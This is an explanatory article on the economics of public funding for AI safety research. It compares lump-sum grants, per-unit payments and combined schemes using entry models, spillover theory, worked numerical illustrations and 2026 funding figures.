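# Public funding for AI safety research: how grants, per-unit payments and combined schemes affect the size and output of the field

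## Why AI safety research is underfunded, and the ways governments can pay for it

Public funding for AI safety research is money that governments spend, or give up in tax revenue, to support work meant to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. That work includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the aims people set for it), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a trained model), robustness (keeping a system reliable under attack or in unfamiliar conditions) and evaluation (testing what a system can and will do). Capability research is meant to make AI systems more able, whatever its effect on safety. A single project can advance both safety and capability.

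The usual argument for public funding is that a company developing AI systems pays the full cost of its safety research but collects only part of the benefit, so it tends to do less than would be good for society. There is less agreement on how governments should respond. They can give fixed grants, pay in proportion to the work done, or combine the two, and the choice affects how many people take up safety research and how much each produces. Direct evidence on these effects in AI safety is scarce, and much of the reasoning relies on economic models and experience in other sciences.

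### What a developer can and cannot capture

In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues published a method for training AI systems on human preferences, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of a system's outputs and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and training pushes the system towards outputs that the second model scores highly. Firms have since refined the method extensively, and it remains central to the most advanced systems, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), a law-and-economics article on insuring AI developers. Companies that adopted RLHF did not have to repay the people who developed it.

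A spillover is a benefit or harm from one party's research that falls on others who did not pay for it. Research findings spill over easily because they are simple to copy. Trout points out that economists find spillovers more often with intangible assets, such as algorithms, than with other assets. AI safety research is mostly intangible. At the extreme, a published result is a public good, because anyone can use it and one person's use leaves no less of it for others.

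Let *c* be the cost of a research project, *b* its value to the developer that pays for it, and *s* its value to everyone else. The developer goes ahead when *b* > *c*, but society gains whenever *b* + *s* > *c*. If a project costs $10 million and is worth $6 million to the developer and $20 million to others, the developer won't do it, and society loses a net gain of $16 million. The case for public support is strongest for projects like this one, because developers already have reason to do those where *b* > *c* without help.

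Part of *s* is avoided harm. Customers can leave a developer whose AI system leaks their data, but the patients of a hospital that someone attacks with the same system never bought anything from that developer. Trout distinguishes accidents that injure customers, where market pressure already encourages care, from accidents that, like pollution, injure third parties. Liability law has to provide most of the incentive to protect third parties, and that incentive is weaker when a company's assets are too small to cover the damage it might cause. *Aligned with whom?*, a Brookings Institution working paper, makes a similar distinction about AI systems' goals: a system can do exactly what its operator wants and still harm the rest of society.

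Set-up costs add to the problem, since a team must hire people, secure computing power and build its tools before it has any results. Suppose a testing tool costs $10 million to build and then saves its developer $1 per customer. A developer with 20 million customers would save $20 million, so it gains by building the tool. If five rivals split those customers equally, each would save only $4 million, so none would recover the cost alone, although the five together would still save $20 million. According to Trout, theoretical work on accidents and liability supports the general point that as competition increases, each firm sells less and the return on a fixed safety investment falls. Data from other industries are mixed, since one study found that more concentrated industries invested more in pollution control, but later work contradicted it.

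Developers still have some reason to pay for safety research. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models businesses that build on an AI model and bear costs when it is unsafe, so its provider can charge them more for access to a safer one. This incentive is limited to the costs that those businesses bear. Safety work also competes with other uses of a developer's resources. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. A developer that expands its safety research therefore gives up some service to customers or some progress on its next model, and it bears that loss alone.

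### The shortfall in exploratory research

Trout observes that much AI safety research makes marginal improvements to established techniques, such as RLHF and its descendants. Companies have a commercial motive for that work because customers notice when a chatbot follows instructions better. He suspects the undersupply is in exploratory work, or primary research, which tries new approaches such as systems that are safe by design or that come with formally verifiable guarantees. Exploratory work has upfront costs and widely shared benefits, which is the standard rationale for public research grants in any science. When it aims to prevent rare catastrophes, it also gives companies no clear or reliable advantage over competitors.

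Trout cautions that it is unclear what mix of incremental and primary research AI safety will need. This matters for public budgets because companies already have some motive to refine present methods, so if refinements turn out to be enough, the shortfall is less important. Many experts doubt that they will be enough for more capable systems. Trout adds that the relevant fields are very young, which suggests there is plenty left to explore. He says serious work on mechanistic interpretability, the study of a neural network's internal workings, began about five years before he wrote. He also says the science of controlling useful but untrustworthy AI systems is under a year old, but this is a slight underestimate, since the founding paper he cites is dated 2024.

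The claim that AI safety research is undersupplied is an inference from general economics. Trout writes that "we should strongly suspect" an undersupply but does not measure one. The closest his article comes to data is a survey of machine learning experts, 70% of whom said that safety research should have more or much more priority. The survey shows what researchers think their field should prioritize, but it cannot show that the extra research would be worth its cost.

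Research in general economics also gives some support to the distinction between exploratory and incremental work. *Basically Trapped* (2025) presents a model of a whole economy in which free markets undersupply basic research. In the model, subsidizing applied research alone leaves welfare almost unchanged, while subsidizing basic research alone raises it by 3.64%. The size of that gain depends on how basic research spills over into applied research. The model assumes a simple linear form for this, which would need data to justify, according to the paper. The model also does not address AI safety specifically.

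Trout thinks public grants "remain essential", but he also proposes that governments require the leading developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single specialised insurer or a mutual that the developers own together. Such an insurer would benefit from safer practice across all its policyholders, so it would have reason to fund research that no single developer would. Trout has a commercial interest in the idea, because he works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that sells insurance for AI. The main limit, which he concedes, is that an insurer has no reason to fund speculative techniques with no bearing on its policyholders' existing products, which leaves the most exploratory work to grants.

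### Three forms of support

A lump-sum grant gives a team or firm a fixed sum, regardless of how much it then produces. The UK government's Alignment Project makes awards of this kind, which typically run from £50,000 to £1 million according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

A per-unit payment rises with the amount of research spending or output. Many countries pay for research in general this way, through tax credits. *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* (Fox, 2025) mentions a proposal from the group Americans for Responsible Innovation for a tax credit on AI companies' alignment research.

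A combined scheme has both a fixed part and a part that rises with spending or output. The closest current example is the privately funded Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on keeping AI systems open to correction. It gives grants in advance and prizes for completed work. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) records $132,000 in grants from the fund's first round and $75,000 in prizes so far. The fund only loosely matches the definition, because the prizes need not go to the people who received the grants.

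### More researchers or more research

Government support can affect both entry and output per team. Entry is the decision of a researcher, team or firm to start doing safety work. Output per team is how much safety research each team does once it has entered. Total research output is the number of teams multiplied by average output per team, so a government can raise it by increasing either one.

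A fixed grant mainly affects whether teams enter the field. A team that would have to spend £500,000 to get started and expects only £400,000 in return will stay out, but a grant of £150,000 would bring it in. Once the team is at work, the grant gives it no new reason to run another experiment, because the experiment's cost and value to the team haven't changed. A team that is short of cash and cannot borrow is an exception, since the grant may pay for work it already wanted to do. A payment of 20p for every pound of research spending gives teams a reason to do more research, because each further pound of research costs them only 80p. It also makes entry somewhat more attractive, because a new team can expect to collect the payment too.

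The number of research teams is an unreliable measure of how much research a field produces. For example, ten teams that each complete six studies a year produce sixty in total. If grants draw in five smaller teams that each complete two, the number of teams rises by half but the total rises by only a sixth, to seventy. If the new teams hire their staff away from existing ones, the total may not rise at all. A per-unit payment that raises the original ten teams' output from six studies each to eight would bring the total to eighty without adding a team. Counts of people have the same weakness. They are usually given in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is the work of one person employed full time, so they measure effort rather than results.

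A government may still want more teams, because new ones can try approaches that existing teams neglect and can work outside the companies whose systems they study. BusinessToday reported that OpenAI gave a similar reason for contributing to the Alignment Project, saying that outside researchers can pursue ideas that do not fit any one organisation's plans. If a government wants new teams for these reasons, a scheme that only makes existing teams more productive will not achieve its aim.

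### What a pound of public money buys

Some public money pays for research that would have happened anyway. Crowding out occurs when public money replaces private spending, and additionality is the research that exists only because of the public money. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology made additionality a criterion for grants from its AI Security Institute, promising priority to innovations "that would not be realised without this support" (DSIT, 2025). The criterion is hard to apply because applicants know far better than the officials reading their proposals what they would do without a grant.

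Taxes also usually cost society more than they raise, because they discourage some work and investment. The cost to society of raising one unit of tax revenue is called the cost of public funds. Suppose it is £1.20 per pound, and a government gives £1 million to a company that would have spent £400,000 of its own money on the same research anyway. The grant costs society £1.2 million to raise and adds £600,000 of research. The other £400,000 stays with the company's owners, who can use it for something else, so the net cost to society is £800,000, or about £1.33 for each additional pound of research. If the whole grant had paid for additional research, the cost would have been £1.20 per pound. If the owners live abroad, the taxpayers' country loses the £400,000 and the cost rises to £2. Governments of countries without large AI developers have to account for this higher cost when they subsidise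 foreign companies.

Welfare-optimal support is the form and amount of funding that maximise total benefits minus total costs, including the cost of public funds. It can differ from the scheme that produces the most research, because at some point another study is worth less than the taxes that pay for it.

### Who pays in 2026

Public money comes from taxpayers, and raising taxes has a cost. Philanthropic donors choose what to support. Company money comes mostly from AI developers, which spend it on research on their own systems or contribute it to outside funds.

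Philanthropists are the largest funders of AI safety researchers outside AI companies. Manifund, a grantmaking platform, lists thirteen funders that together expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. That total overstates funding for AI safety research because some money passes through two funders and is counted twice, and because the largest figure, $1 billion from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also covers other catastrophic risks. Many of the figures are also best guesses. Even so, the field has outgrown older estimates. In March 2025, Fox estimated that worldwide spending on alignment from all sources was under $400 million a year. Coefficient Giving says it alone committed $351 million that year to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field.

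Companies' internal spending on safety research is much harder to see. Anthropic has published a partial figure, estimating that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026 went to safety, according to BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The company calls the estimate conservative and notes that some safety research depends more on people than on computing power.

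Governments fund AI safety research through their own institutes as well as through grants. In October 2026 the British government announced a further £120 million for its AI Security Institute, which tests the most powerful models before release, as The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work on subjects such as interpretability and control.

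The categories overlap. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, according to DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and philanthropic funders also contributed. A grant from a government programme can therefore include a developer's money. Its additionality then depends on what the researchers would have done without the grant and on what the developer would otherwise have done with the money.

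## Fixed grants and per-unit payments compared in a model of entry

No published paper appears to compare fixed grants with per-unit payments for AI safety research in a formal model. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review of the evidence on advanced AI, noted that even direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking. The few formal models in the area were built for other questions. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) and an undated research summary, *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, both study developers racing each other and treat a subsidy as a discount on what a developer spends.

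The closest paper is *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, in which one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms. The provider and the firms can each pay for extra safety training, and a subsidy lowers the price of each additional data point. The subsidy's effect depends on who receives it and whether the firms still pay for safety training. If they do, they cut back whenever the provider does more, by just enough to leave the safety of their products unchanged. A subsidy to the provider then crowds out the firms' spending, whereas a subsidy to the firms makes their products safer. If the provider already does so much that the firms have stopped paying for training, it is the subsidy to the provider that improves safety.

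The same model separates fixed from per-unit amounts, but for fees rather than subsidies. Providers measure use in tokens, small chunks of text. A fee on top of the running cost of each token makes every extra sale costlier for a firm, so the firm produces less. A subscription that charges a fixed sum plus only the running cost of each token does not change how much the firm produces. The paper likens this to the textbook difference between marginal and lump-sum taxes, and the same logic applies to subsidies. But the model has one provider and a set number of firms, so it can't be used to tell whether support would bring new research teams into the field. It also leaves out catastrophic risks.

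### An illustration with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from data on AI safety. Suppose that a team spends *x*²/2 to produce *x* units of safety research. Each additional half-unit costs more than the one before, with the first costing 0.125 and the second 0.375. The team earns 1 per unit, perhaps from clients or from using the results in its own products. Other people gain a further 1 per unit but pay nothing for it. All amounts of money are in units of, say, £1 million.

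A team must also pay a set-up cost before it can start. There are 400 potential teams, with set-up costs spread evenly from 0 to 4, so there are 100 teams for each unit of cost.

A team expands until one more unit would cost as much as it earns. Without support, it stops at *x* = 1. It earns 1, spends 0.5 on the research and has 0.5 left to cover its set-up cost. The 50 teams with set-up costs below 0.5 therefore enter, and together they produce 50 units of research.

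Welfare is the value of the research to everyone minus its total cost. Each of the 50 teams produces one unit, which is worth 2 and costs 0.5 to produce, so the gain is 1.5 per team and 75 in total. Set-up costs average 0.25 per team and add up to 12.5, which leaves welfare of 62.5.

Now suppose the government pays *s* per unit of research and gives each team a fixed grant *g*. A team produces *x* = 1 + *s*, because each unit brings in 1 + *s*. It has *x*²/2 + *g* left for its set-up cost, so 100 × (*x*²/2 + *g*) teams enter. Only *s* changes how much each team produces. *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms* (2026) uses a similar formula for software developers who build on an AI company's platform, where each invests in proportion to its own return plus the subsidy.

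### The same budget spent in two ways

A payment of 1 per unit doubles each team's output to 2 units. Each team takes in 4 and spends 2 on research, so it can afford a set-up cost of up to 2. As a result, 200 teams enter and produce 400 units, and the government pays out 400. Each team's research is worth 4 and costs 2, a gain of 2 per team and 400 across the field. Subtracting total set-up costs of 200 leaves welfare of 200.

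If the government spends the same 400 on equal grants, 100 × (0.5 + *g*) teams enter and each receives *g*. Total spending is then 100 × (0.5 + *g*) × *g* = 400, which gives *g* ≈ 1.77. About 227 teams enter, but each still produces one unit, so the field produces about 227 units and welfare is about 83. This is 27 more teams than under the per-unit payment, but 173 fewer units of research.

The 50 teams that would have entered anyway receive grants totalling about 88 and do no extra research in return. The grants also attract teams that cost more to set up than they are worth. A team producing one unit brings a gain of 1.5 before set-up costs, yet about 77 of the teams that enter have set-up costs above 1.5. The per-unit payment avoids this because it equals the benefit to others, so a team compares the full value of its research with the full cost and enters only when society gains.

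Comparing the schemes at a budget of 400 understates how well grants can do, because that is far too much to spend on them. The best grant in this example is 1 per team, which costs 150 in total and produces welfare of 112.5. If the government spent the same 150 on per-unit payments, slightly fewer teams would produce more research and higher welfare.

| Support | Public budget | Teams | Units of research | Welfare |
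|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 | 50 | 62.5 |
| Payment of 1 per unit | 400 | 200 | 400 | 200 |
| Grant of 1.77 per team | 400 | 227 | 227 | 83 |
| Payment of 0.66 per unit | 150 | 137 | 228 | 172 |
| Grant of 1 per team | 150 | 150 | 150 | 112.5 |

These results depend on teams being able to do more when they earn more. If teams could not hire more researchers or get more computing power, and so each produced exactly one unit whatever its pay, a payment of 1 per unit would be the same as a grant of 1. In the example, doubling what a team earns per unit doubles its output, which is a strong response.

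### When public money costs more than it raises

The figures so far leave out the cost of raising taxes. Suppose instead that the cost of public funds is 1.3, so that each unit the government pays out costs taxpayers 1.3. This is also an assumption rather than an estimate. Welfare then falls by 0.3 for each unit paid out, because research teams receive the other 1.

Take a per-unit payment with no fixed part. With *s* = *x* − 1, 50*x*² teams enter. Their research brings a gain of 50*x*² × (2*x* − *x*²/2), their set-up costs come to 12.5*x*⁴, and the extra cost of taxes is 0.3 × 50*x*² × (*x* − 1)*x*. Together these give:

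welfare = 115*x*³ − 52.5*x*⁴

This is highest at *x* ≈ 1.64, so the best payment is about 0.64 per unit and welfare is 127.5.

A combined scheme can do slightly better. If each team produces a little more and the government adjusts the fixed part to keep the team's profit unchanged, the number of teams stays the same. At a per-unit rate of *s*, one more unit is worth 2 and costs 1 + *s* to produce, so society gains 1 − *s*. The team earns back only 1 of its cost, so the government has to cover the remaining *s*, and raising that money costs society an extra 0.3*s*. More research is worthwhile until 1 − *s* = 0.3*s*. The best rate is therefore 1/1.3, or about 0.77, which is the benefit to others divided by the cost of public funds.

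At this rate each team produces about 1.77 units and has 1.565 left for its set-up cost. If there were no fixed part, about 157 teams would enter. The last of them has a set-up cost of 1.565, so it breaks even, and other people gain 1.77 from its research. The government pays it 0.77 × 1.77 = 1.36, which costs society 1.3 × 1.36 = 1.77 once taxes are counted, so the last team adds nothing to welfare.

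Teams with lower set-up costs receive the same 1.36 and keep much of it as profit. A charge for entry recovers some of that profit from every team, and at first it drives away only teams that add almost nothing. This is why the fixed part turns negative. As the charge rises, the teams it drives away become more valuable. With a charge of *f*, the last team to enter adds 1.3*f* to welfare, because the government now pays it that much less in social cost. Raising the charge by a tiny amount *d* loses 100*d* teams, and so 130*fd* of welfare. It saves 0.3*d* on each of the remaining 100 × (1.565 − *f*) teams. The two are equal when:

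130*f* = 30 × (1.565 − *f*)

The solution is a charge of about 0.29 per team, with welfare of 129.4.

| Best scheme of each kind | Public budget | Teams | Units of research | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant of 0.53 per team | 55 | 103 | 103 | 85.1 |
| Payment of 0.64 per unit | 143 | 135 | 222 | 127.5 |
| Payment of 0.77 per unit, entry charge of 0.29 | 136 | 127 | 225 | 129.4 |

The entry charge raises welfare by only 1.5%, so the cost of administering it could easily cancel the gain. Switching from grants to per-unit payments matters far more. Instead of collecting the charge, the government could pay 0.77 for each unit a team produces beyond the first 0.38, which would leave each team with the same amount.

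The charge is positive whenever public money costs more than 1. If the cost is 1.2, the best scheme pays 0.83 per unit and charges 0.24. If the cost is 1.5, it pays 0.67 and charges 0.35.

### Support based on each team's costs

The grants above go to every team that enters, but real grant programmes choose whom to fund. If officials knew each team's set-up cost, they could offer it just enough to make it enter. They would pay nothing to the 50 teams that enter anyway, and would turn away teams with set-up costs above about 1.27. Welfare would be about 101, compared with 85.1 under the best equal grant. This is still well below welfare under the per-unit payment, because each team still produces only one unit.

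The government could also reimburse a share of each team's costs, including its set-up costs. If raising taxes had no extra cost to society, reimbursing half would lead to the same 200 teams and 400 units as a payment of 1 per unit, but with a budget of 300 instead of 400. Teams that are expensive to set up receive more and cheap ones receive less, so less public money ends up as profit. When each unit of public money costs society 1.3, the best share is about 42% and welfare is 139.4, higher than under the payment with an entry charge. The payment with an entry charge is the best scheme only among those that apply the same fixed sum and the same rate per unit to every team.

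Reimbursing costs works only if recipients report them honestly. A company that does both safety and capability research could claim capability work as safety work, and officials would struggle to dispute this when a project advances both.

### Teams that cannot pay to get started

The model has so far assumed that any team expecting a profit can find the money to start. If teams instead have no savings and cannot borrow, payments for finished research arrive too late to cover set-up costs, so no team would enter at any rate.

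A grant of *g* at the start lets teams with set-up costs up to *g* enter, so 100*g* teams do. With public money still costing 1.3, welfare becomes 100*g* × (2.3*x* − 0.8*x*²) − 80*g*². It is highest when the government gives each team about 1.03 at the start and pays 0.44 per unit afterwards. About 103 teams then enter and produce 149 units, and welfare is 85.4. The best grant without a per-unit payment gives welfare of 70.3, so a per-unit payment is still worth adding even though the fixed part is now positive.

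A loan would do better than a grant if teams reliably repaid it, because teams that are short of cash need money early but may not need to keep it. The government could lend each team 1.272 to set up, pay it 0.77 per unit of research, and collect 1.565 when the work is done. Each team would then repay 0.293 more than it borrowed, which equals the entry charge in the earlier scheme, so welfare returns to 129.4. In practice, some research fails, and a team with no results and no income could not repay.

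New, independent safety teams plausibly face this problem. They often have nothing to sell yet, and a lender cannot seize an unfinished idea if the team defaults. The *International AI Safety Report* observes that start-ups often work with larger companies, or seek to be bought by them, to overcome barriers to entry such as the cost of training a general-purpose model. A safety team that did this would get the money it needs but might lose its independence, which may be the reason a government wanted to fund it. The argument is much weaker for leading AI developers, which can pay for a new safety team out of revenue or investors' money.

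### Research that is hard to measure

A per-unit payment requires someone to count the units. In a 1991 paper, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs in which an employer can measure only some of the tasks. Higher pay for the measurable tasks draws effort away from the rest, so an employer may do better to pay a fixed wage, even when good measures exist for part of the job. For example, teachers paid according to test scores have reason to drill pupils for the test and spend less time on curiosity or clear writing.

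The same thing can happen in the illustration. Suppose half of each team's research is easy to count, such as tests of known weaknesses, and half is hard to count, such as an explanation of why a training method fails. Let a countable unit be worth 0.5 to other people and an uncountable unit 1.5, so that the average is still 1. Both kinds earn the team the same amount and cost the same to produce, so it has no financial reason to prefer one.

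Any payment for countable research, however small, then makes it worthwhile for the team to do only that kind of research. The benefit to others falls from 1 per unit to 0.5. Even with the best rate and entry charge, welfare is 48.5, compared with 62.5 without any support. A grant of 0.53 per team does not change the mix of research and produces welfare of 85.1. Real teams would probably shift their effort less abruptly, since researchers care about more than money and cannot always switch between kinds of work. But the example shows that a badly targeted per-unit payment can result in lower welfare than no support.

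AI safety has this difficulty. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *ai safety prizes*, expresses pessimism that anyone can describe a solution to the alignment problem in enough detail to write the rules of a technical prize. Another post, *assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, warns of people who pursue visible safety metrics instead of safety itself. These are opinions, but they fit the nature of the work. A team paid for each fault it finds in a model has reason to report many trivial faults and skip the months of work that might uncover a dangerous one.

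A per-unit payment could work for safety research that is easier to count. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* measures safety work by the number of data points a company uses for training, and it covers only problems that more data can reduce, such as toxic output or unqualified advice. But developers already have some commercial reason to do this work, and the exploratory research that Trout thinks is most undersupplied has no comparable measure.

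Even a good count of research might not measure its benefit to others. The best rate in the model depends on that benefit, which will differ between teams. *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms* makes a similar point about AI platforms, which can target a subsidy to each developer's contribution if they can measure that developer's spillover perfectly. Governments are unlikely to have such measurements for safety research.

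Grants also have a measurement problem, because officials must judge a proposal before anyone has done the work. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a review of what companies study and why, notes that research success is difficult to predict. A funder that chooses badly wastes the grant, but it does not give every team in the field a reason to do the wrong kind of research.

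### Duplicated work and excess entry

In the illustration, a new team never affects what existing teams produce. In practice, two teams may work toward the same result, and the second to finish adds little. *Free entry and social inefficiency* (Mankiw and Whinston, 1986) showed that such overlap can lead too many firms to enter a market.

Their model has two stages. Firms first decide whether to pay a set-up cost, and those that enter then compete. The government can control how many firms enter but not how they behave afterwards. The theorem makes three assumptions about a market in which all firms sell the same product:

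- Total output rises as more firms enter, but never passes some upper limit.
- Each firm's output falls as more firms enter, because newcomers take customers from existing firms. Mankiw and Whinston call this business stealing.
- The price never falls below the cost of producing one more unit.

Let *N* be the number of firms, *q* the output of each, *P* the price and *c*′ the cost of one more unit. The effect on welfare of one more firm is:

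change in welfare = the new firm's profit + *N* × (*P* − *c*′) × (change in *q*)

When the price is above *c*′, the last part is negative because *q* falls as firms enter. Firms keep entering until the last one makes zero profit, and another firm would then reduce welfare. The new firm counts the sales it takes from other firms as a gain, but society gains nothing from that transfer and pays another set-up cost.

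Mankiw and Whinston give an example with a straight-line demand curve and firms that compete by choosing how much to produce. If the best number of firms is three, seven enter; if it is five, thirteen enter; and if it is eight, twenty-six enter. The excess entry loses only 7.8%, 5.2% and 3.8%, respectively, of the total gains the market could have produced. A tax on entry would raise welfare in this example. Too few firms can also enter, because one firm cannot capture all the value it creates, but the shortfall is never more than one firm.

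The theorem does not apply directly to AI safety, where teams mostly give their findings away. A new team instead competes with the others for credit for discoveries, donors' money and scarce staff. Suppose that in the illustration each team's first half-unit of work repeats what others have found. The team still earns its usual 1 per unit, but other people gain nothing from that half-unit. The best payment remains 0.77 per unit, and the entry charge rises from 0.29 to 0.61. Duplicated work therefore strengthens the case against grants that encourage entry, unlike cash shortages or measurement problems.

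Differences between teams have the opposite effect. When products vary, Mankiw and Whinston find that a new firm can create value for customers that it does not collect as profit, so too few firms may enter. A research team with a new approach may likewise benefit others beyond the amount of research it produces, for instance by showing that a neglected method works. In the illustration, the entry charge is zero if this extra benefit is about 0.47 per team. If the benefit is 1, the best scheme adds a grant of 0.33 to the per-unit payment.

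Teams can also make each other more productive by sharing tools and data. *Free entry versus socially optimal entry* (2014), which extends the theorem, finds that entry is always too low when each new firm leads the others to produce more. Waiting can also keep entry too low. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a firm may delay deploying an AI system to learn from its rivals' experiments. A safety team could similarly wait until someone else has built the basic tools.

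New teams can also raise one another's set-up costs. In *Staged Entry* (2025), a model of firms that enter in several steps, the social cost of one more entrant is its own set-up cost plus any increase it causes in everyone else's. Suppose there are 100 existing teams and a newcomer makes specialist staff harder to find, which costs each of them £2,000 in lost time. The newcomer then imposes a total cost of £200,000 on the rest of the field. Higher salaries would not add to the social cost in the same way, because the researchers receive the money.

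Deciding whether safety research has too many or too few teams therefore requires data, which are hard to get. *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting* was one of the first attempts to measure the cost of excess entry in any industry. It used advertising prices, listening figures and the number of stations in 135 American metropolitan areas to estimate how listening and revenue change as stations are added. Research has no equivalent of listening figures to show how many findings a new team takes from the others.

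Duplication is most plausible where outside teams do the same work as AI companies. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* argues that safety work similar to that of companies usually changes little, whereas more ambitious approaches can make a difference. Its argument rests on a simplified model, but it agrees with the economics, because a public grant for research that a company would have done anyway pays for a second copy. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* suggests that outside funders should also consider which institutions suit the work, and gives university research on mechanistic interpretability as a possible example.

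### The form of support for different teams

The difficulty of measuring research output is the strongest reason to depart from per-unit payments in AI safety, because it affects both large developers and small teams and is worst for exploratory research. A grant is probably the best form of support for an independent team exploring a new approach. The team needs money before it has results, and paying it for whatever officials can count might push it towards less useful research. A new approach is also less likely to duplicate other work, so officials should give weight to whether anyone else is pursuing the same idea.

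A per-unit payment suits a large developer that refines known safety methods better than a grant does, because the developer can pay its own set-up costs and already does some of the work, and auditors can count at least part of that work. Paying only for research above a minimum amount avoids rewarding some of what the developer would have done without help. The rate should be lower if the developer would relabel capability research as safety research to collect the payment, and if relabelling is easy enough, the best rate may be zero.

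## Safety research that also benefits other developers

A developer that publishes a safety method may lose customers to competitors that use it to improve their own products. This risk weakens the developer's reason to do safety research. However, the industry also needs less of this research when several developers can use the results of one project.

The economist Michael Spence's *Cost Reduction, Competition, and Industry Performance* (1984) models firms that do research to lower their production costs. Firms have less incentive to do this research when their findings spread to competitors. Secrecy would restore the incentive, but firms would then have to repeat one another's work. Spence argued that a subsidy can restore the incentive while still letting findings spread, so an industry with large spillovers and a subsidy can perform better than one in which firms keep their findings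 to themselves.

### When joint research exceeds rival research

Competing firms could also plan their research together. The standard model of this choice comes from d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*. Two firms sell the same product and do research to lower their costs. If they do *x*₁ and *x*₂ units of research, firm 1's cost of making one unit of the product is:

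*A* − *x*₁ − *βx*₂

*A* is the cost without any research, and *β* is the spillover parameter, which lies between 0 and 1. If *β* is 0.3, research that cuts firm 2's unit cost by £1 also cuts firm 1's by 30p.

The firms first choose how much research to do and then compete for sales. They can choose separately, each maximising its own profit, or jointly, maximising their combined profit. When *β* is above 0.5, they do more research if they choose jointly than separately.

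The threshold comes from two opposing effects of firm 1's research on firm 2. The spillover lowers firm 2's costs, but firm 1's own costs fall by more, so firm 1 produces more, the price drops and firm 2 loses sales. For each unit of firm 1's research, firm 2's output changes in proportion to 2*β* − 1, which is zero when *β* is 0.5. When *β* is lower, research harms the rival on balance, so firms that decide jointly do less of it than firms that decide separately, and the reverse holds when *β* is higher.

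The table applies their formulas to an example. The highest price any customer would pay is £100 above *A*, each extra unit of output lowers the price by £1, and *x* units of research cost 2*x*².

| Spillover *β* | Research per firm, chosen separately | Research per firm, chosen jointly | Best for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11.4 | 7.2 | 18.3 |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 26.1 |
| 0.8 | 7.6 | 12.2 | 37.8 |

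Even with large spillovers, joint research in this example reaches only about a third of the best amount, partly because the firms also produce less than would be best for society. There is therefore still a case for public money when firms are allowed to cooperate. Hinloopen compared the two policies in *Subsidizing cooperative and noncooperative R&D in duopoly with spillovers* and found that subsidies generally promote more research.

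No one appears to have estimated *β* for AI safety research. In an erratum, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) suggested that generic, early-stage research spills over more than specific product development, because firms find it harder to keep the results to themselves. By that reasoning, exploratory safety research would have a higher *β* than work adapting a known method to one company's product.

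The model has a weakness when spillovers are large. Hinloopen (2000), in *More subsidizing Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, acknowledged this criticism by the economist Rabah Amir. In the model, each firm's own research has diminishing returns, but the other firm's findings are added to its results at no cost. If firm 1 already does a lot of research and firm 2 does little, an extra pound spent by firm 2 can lower firm 1's costs by more than an extra pound spent by firm 1. The 0.5 threshold is therefore more useful as a guide to the direction of the effect than as a figure to apply to AI companies.

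### Research by a provider and its clients

Some of the developers that benefit from a language model provider's safety research are its own customers. Nikita Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* covers this case. The provider's *m* client firms might be competing travel agencies that use its model to answer customers. If the model gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency bears the cost, not the provider.

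The model has four steps:

1. The provider chooses *n*, the amount of data it uses for safety training.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for access.
3. Each firm chooses *k*, the amount of safety data it adds itself.
4. The firms decide how much to produce and compete for customers.

The safety level of a firm's product is *k* + *n*^*ρ*, where *k* is the number of the firm's own data points, *n* is the number of the provider's, and *ρ*, which is between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's data carry over to the firm's task. If *ρ* is 1/2, then 25 of the provider's data points are worth 5 of the firm's own. Because *n* includes a baseline of 1 for the model's safety before any extra training, the provider pays for *n* − 1 points.

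Each firm has a target safety level, *k*ₘ, at which one more data point would cost as much as it saves in accidents. The target is higher when accidents are costly and lower when data are expensive. The firm buys only what it needs to reach the target:

*k*\* = max(0, *k*ₘ − *n*^*ρ*)

Suppose there are ten firms, *ρ* is 1/2, *k*ₘ is 8, and a data point costs 1 whoever buys it. The firms pay subscription fees, and the provider has a bargaining power of 1/2, so it collects half of each firm's gain from the deal. The provider then chooses *n* = 6.25. This gives every firm a starting safety level of 2.5, and each adds 5.5 of its own to reach 8.

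At this point, one more data point from the provider would save each of the ten firms about 0.2 of a data point, or about 2 in total. The provider would collect half of that saving in higher fees, which just covers its cost of 1, so it stops. The industry as a whole would gain from more data until the total saving from one more data point fell to 1, at *n* = 25. The firms would be willing to pay the provider for the extra data, but each negotiates its own fee after the provider has chosen *n*, and no single firm has reason to pay for data that help the other nine.

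If the government pays half of the provider's data costs, the provider chooses *n* = 25. Each firm then cuts its own data from 5.5 to 3. Safety stays at 8, but total spending on data falls from 60.25 to 54 because less work is duplicated.

Paying half of the firms' costs has a different effect. If accident costs halve whenever the safety level doubles, the target rises to 11.3 and the firms buy much more data. The provider cuts back to *n* = 1.56, because its data save the firms less money once their own are cheap. A provider and its clients can therefore each crowd out the other's data.

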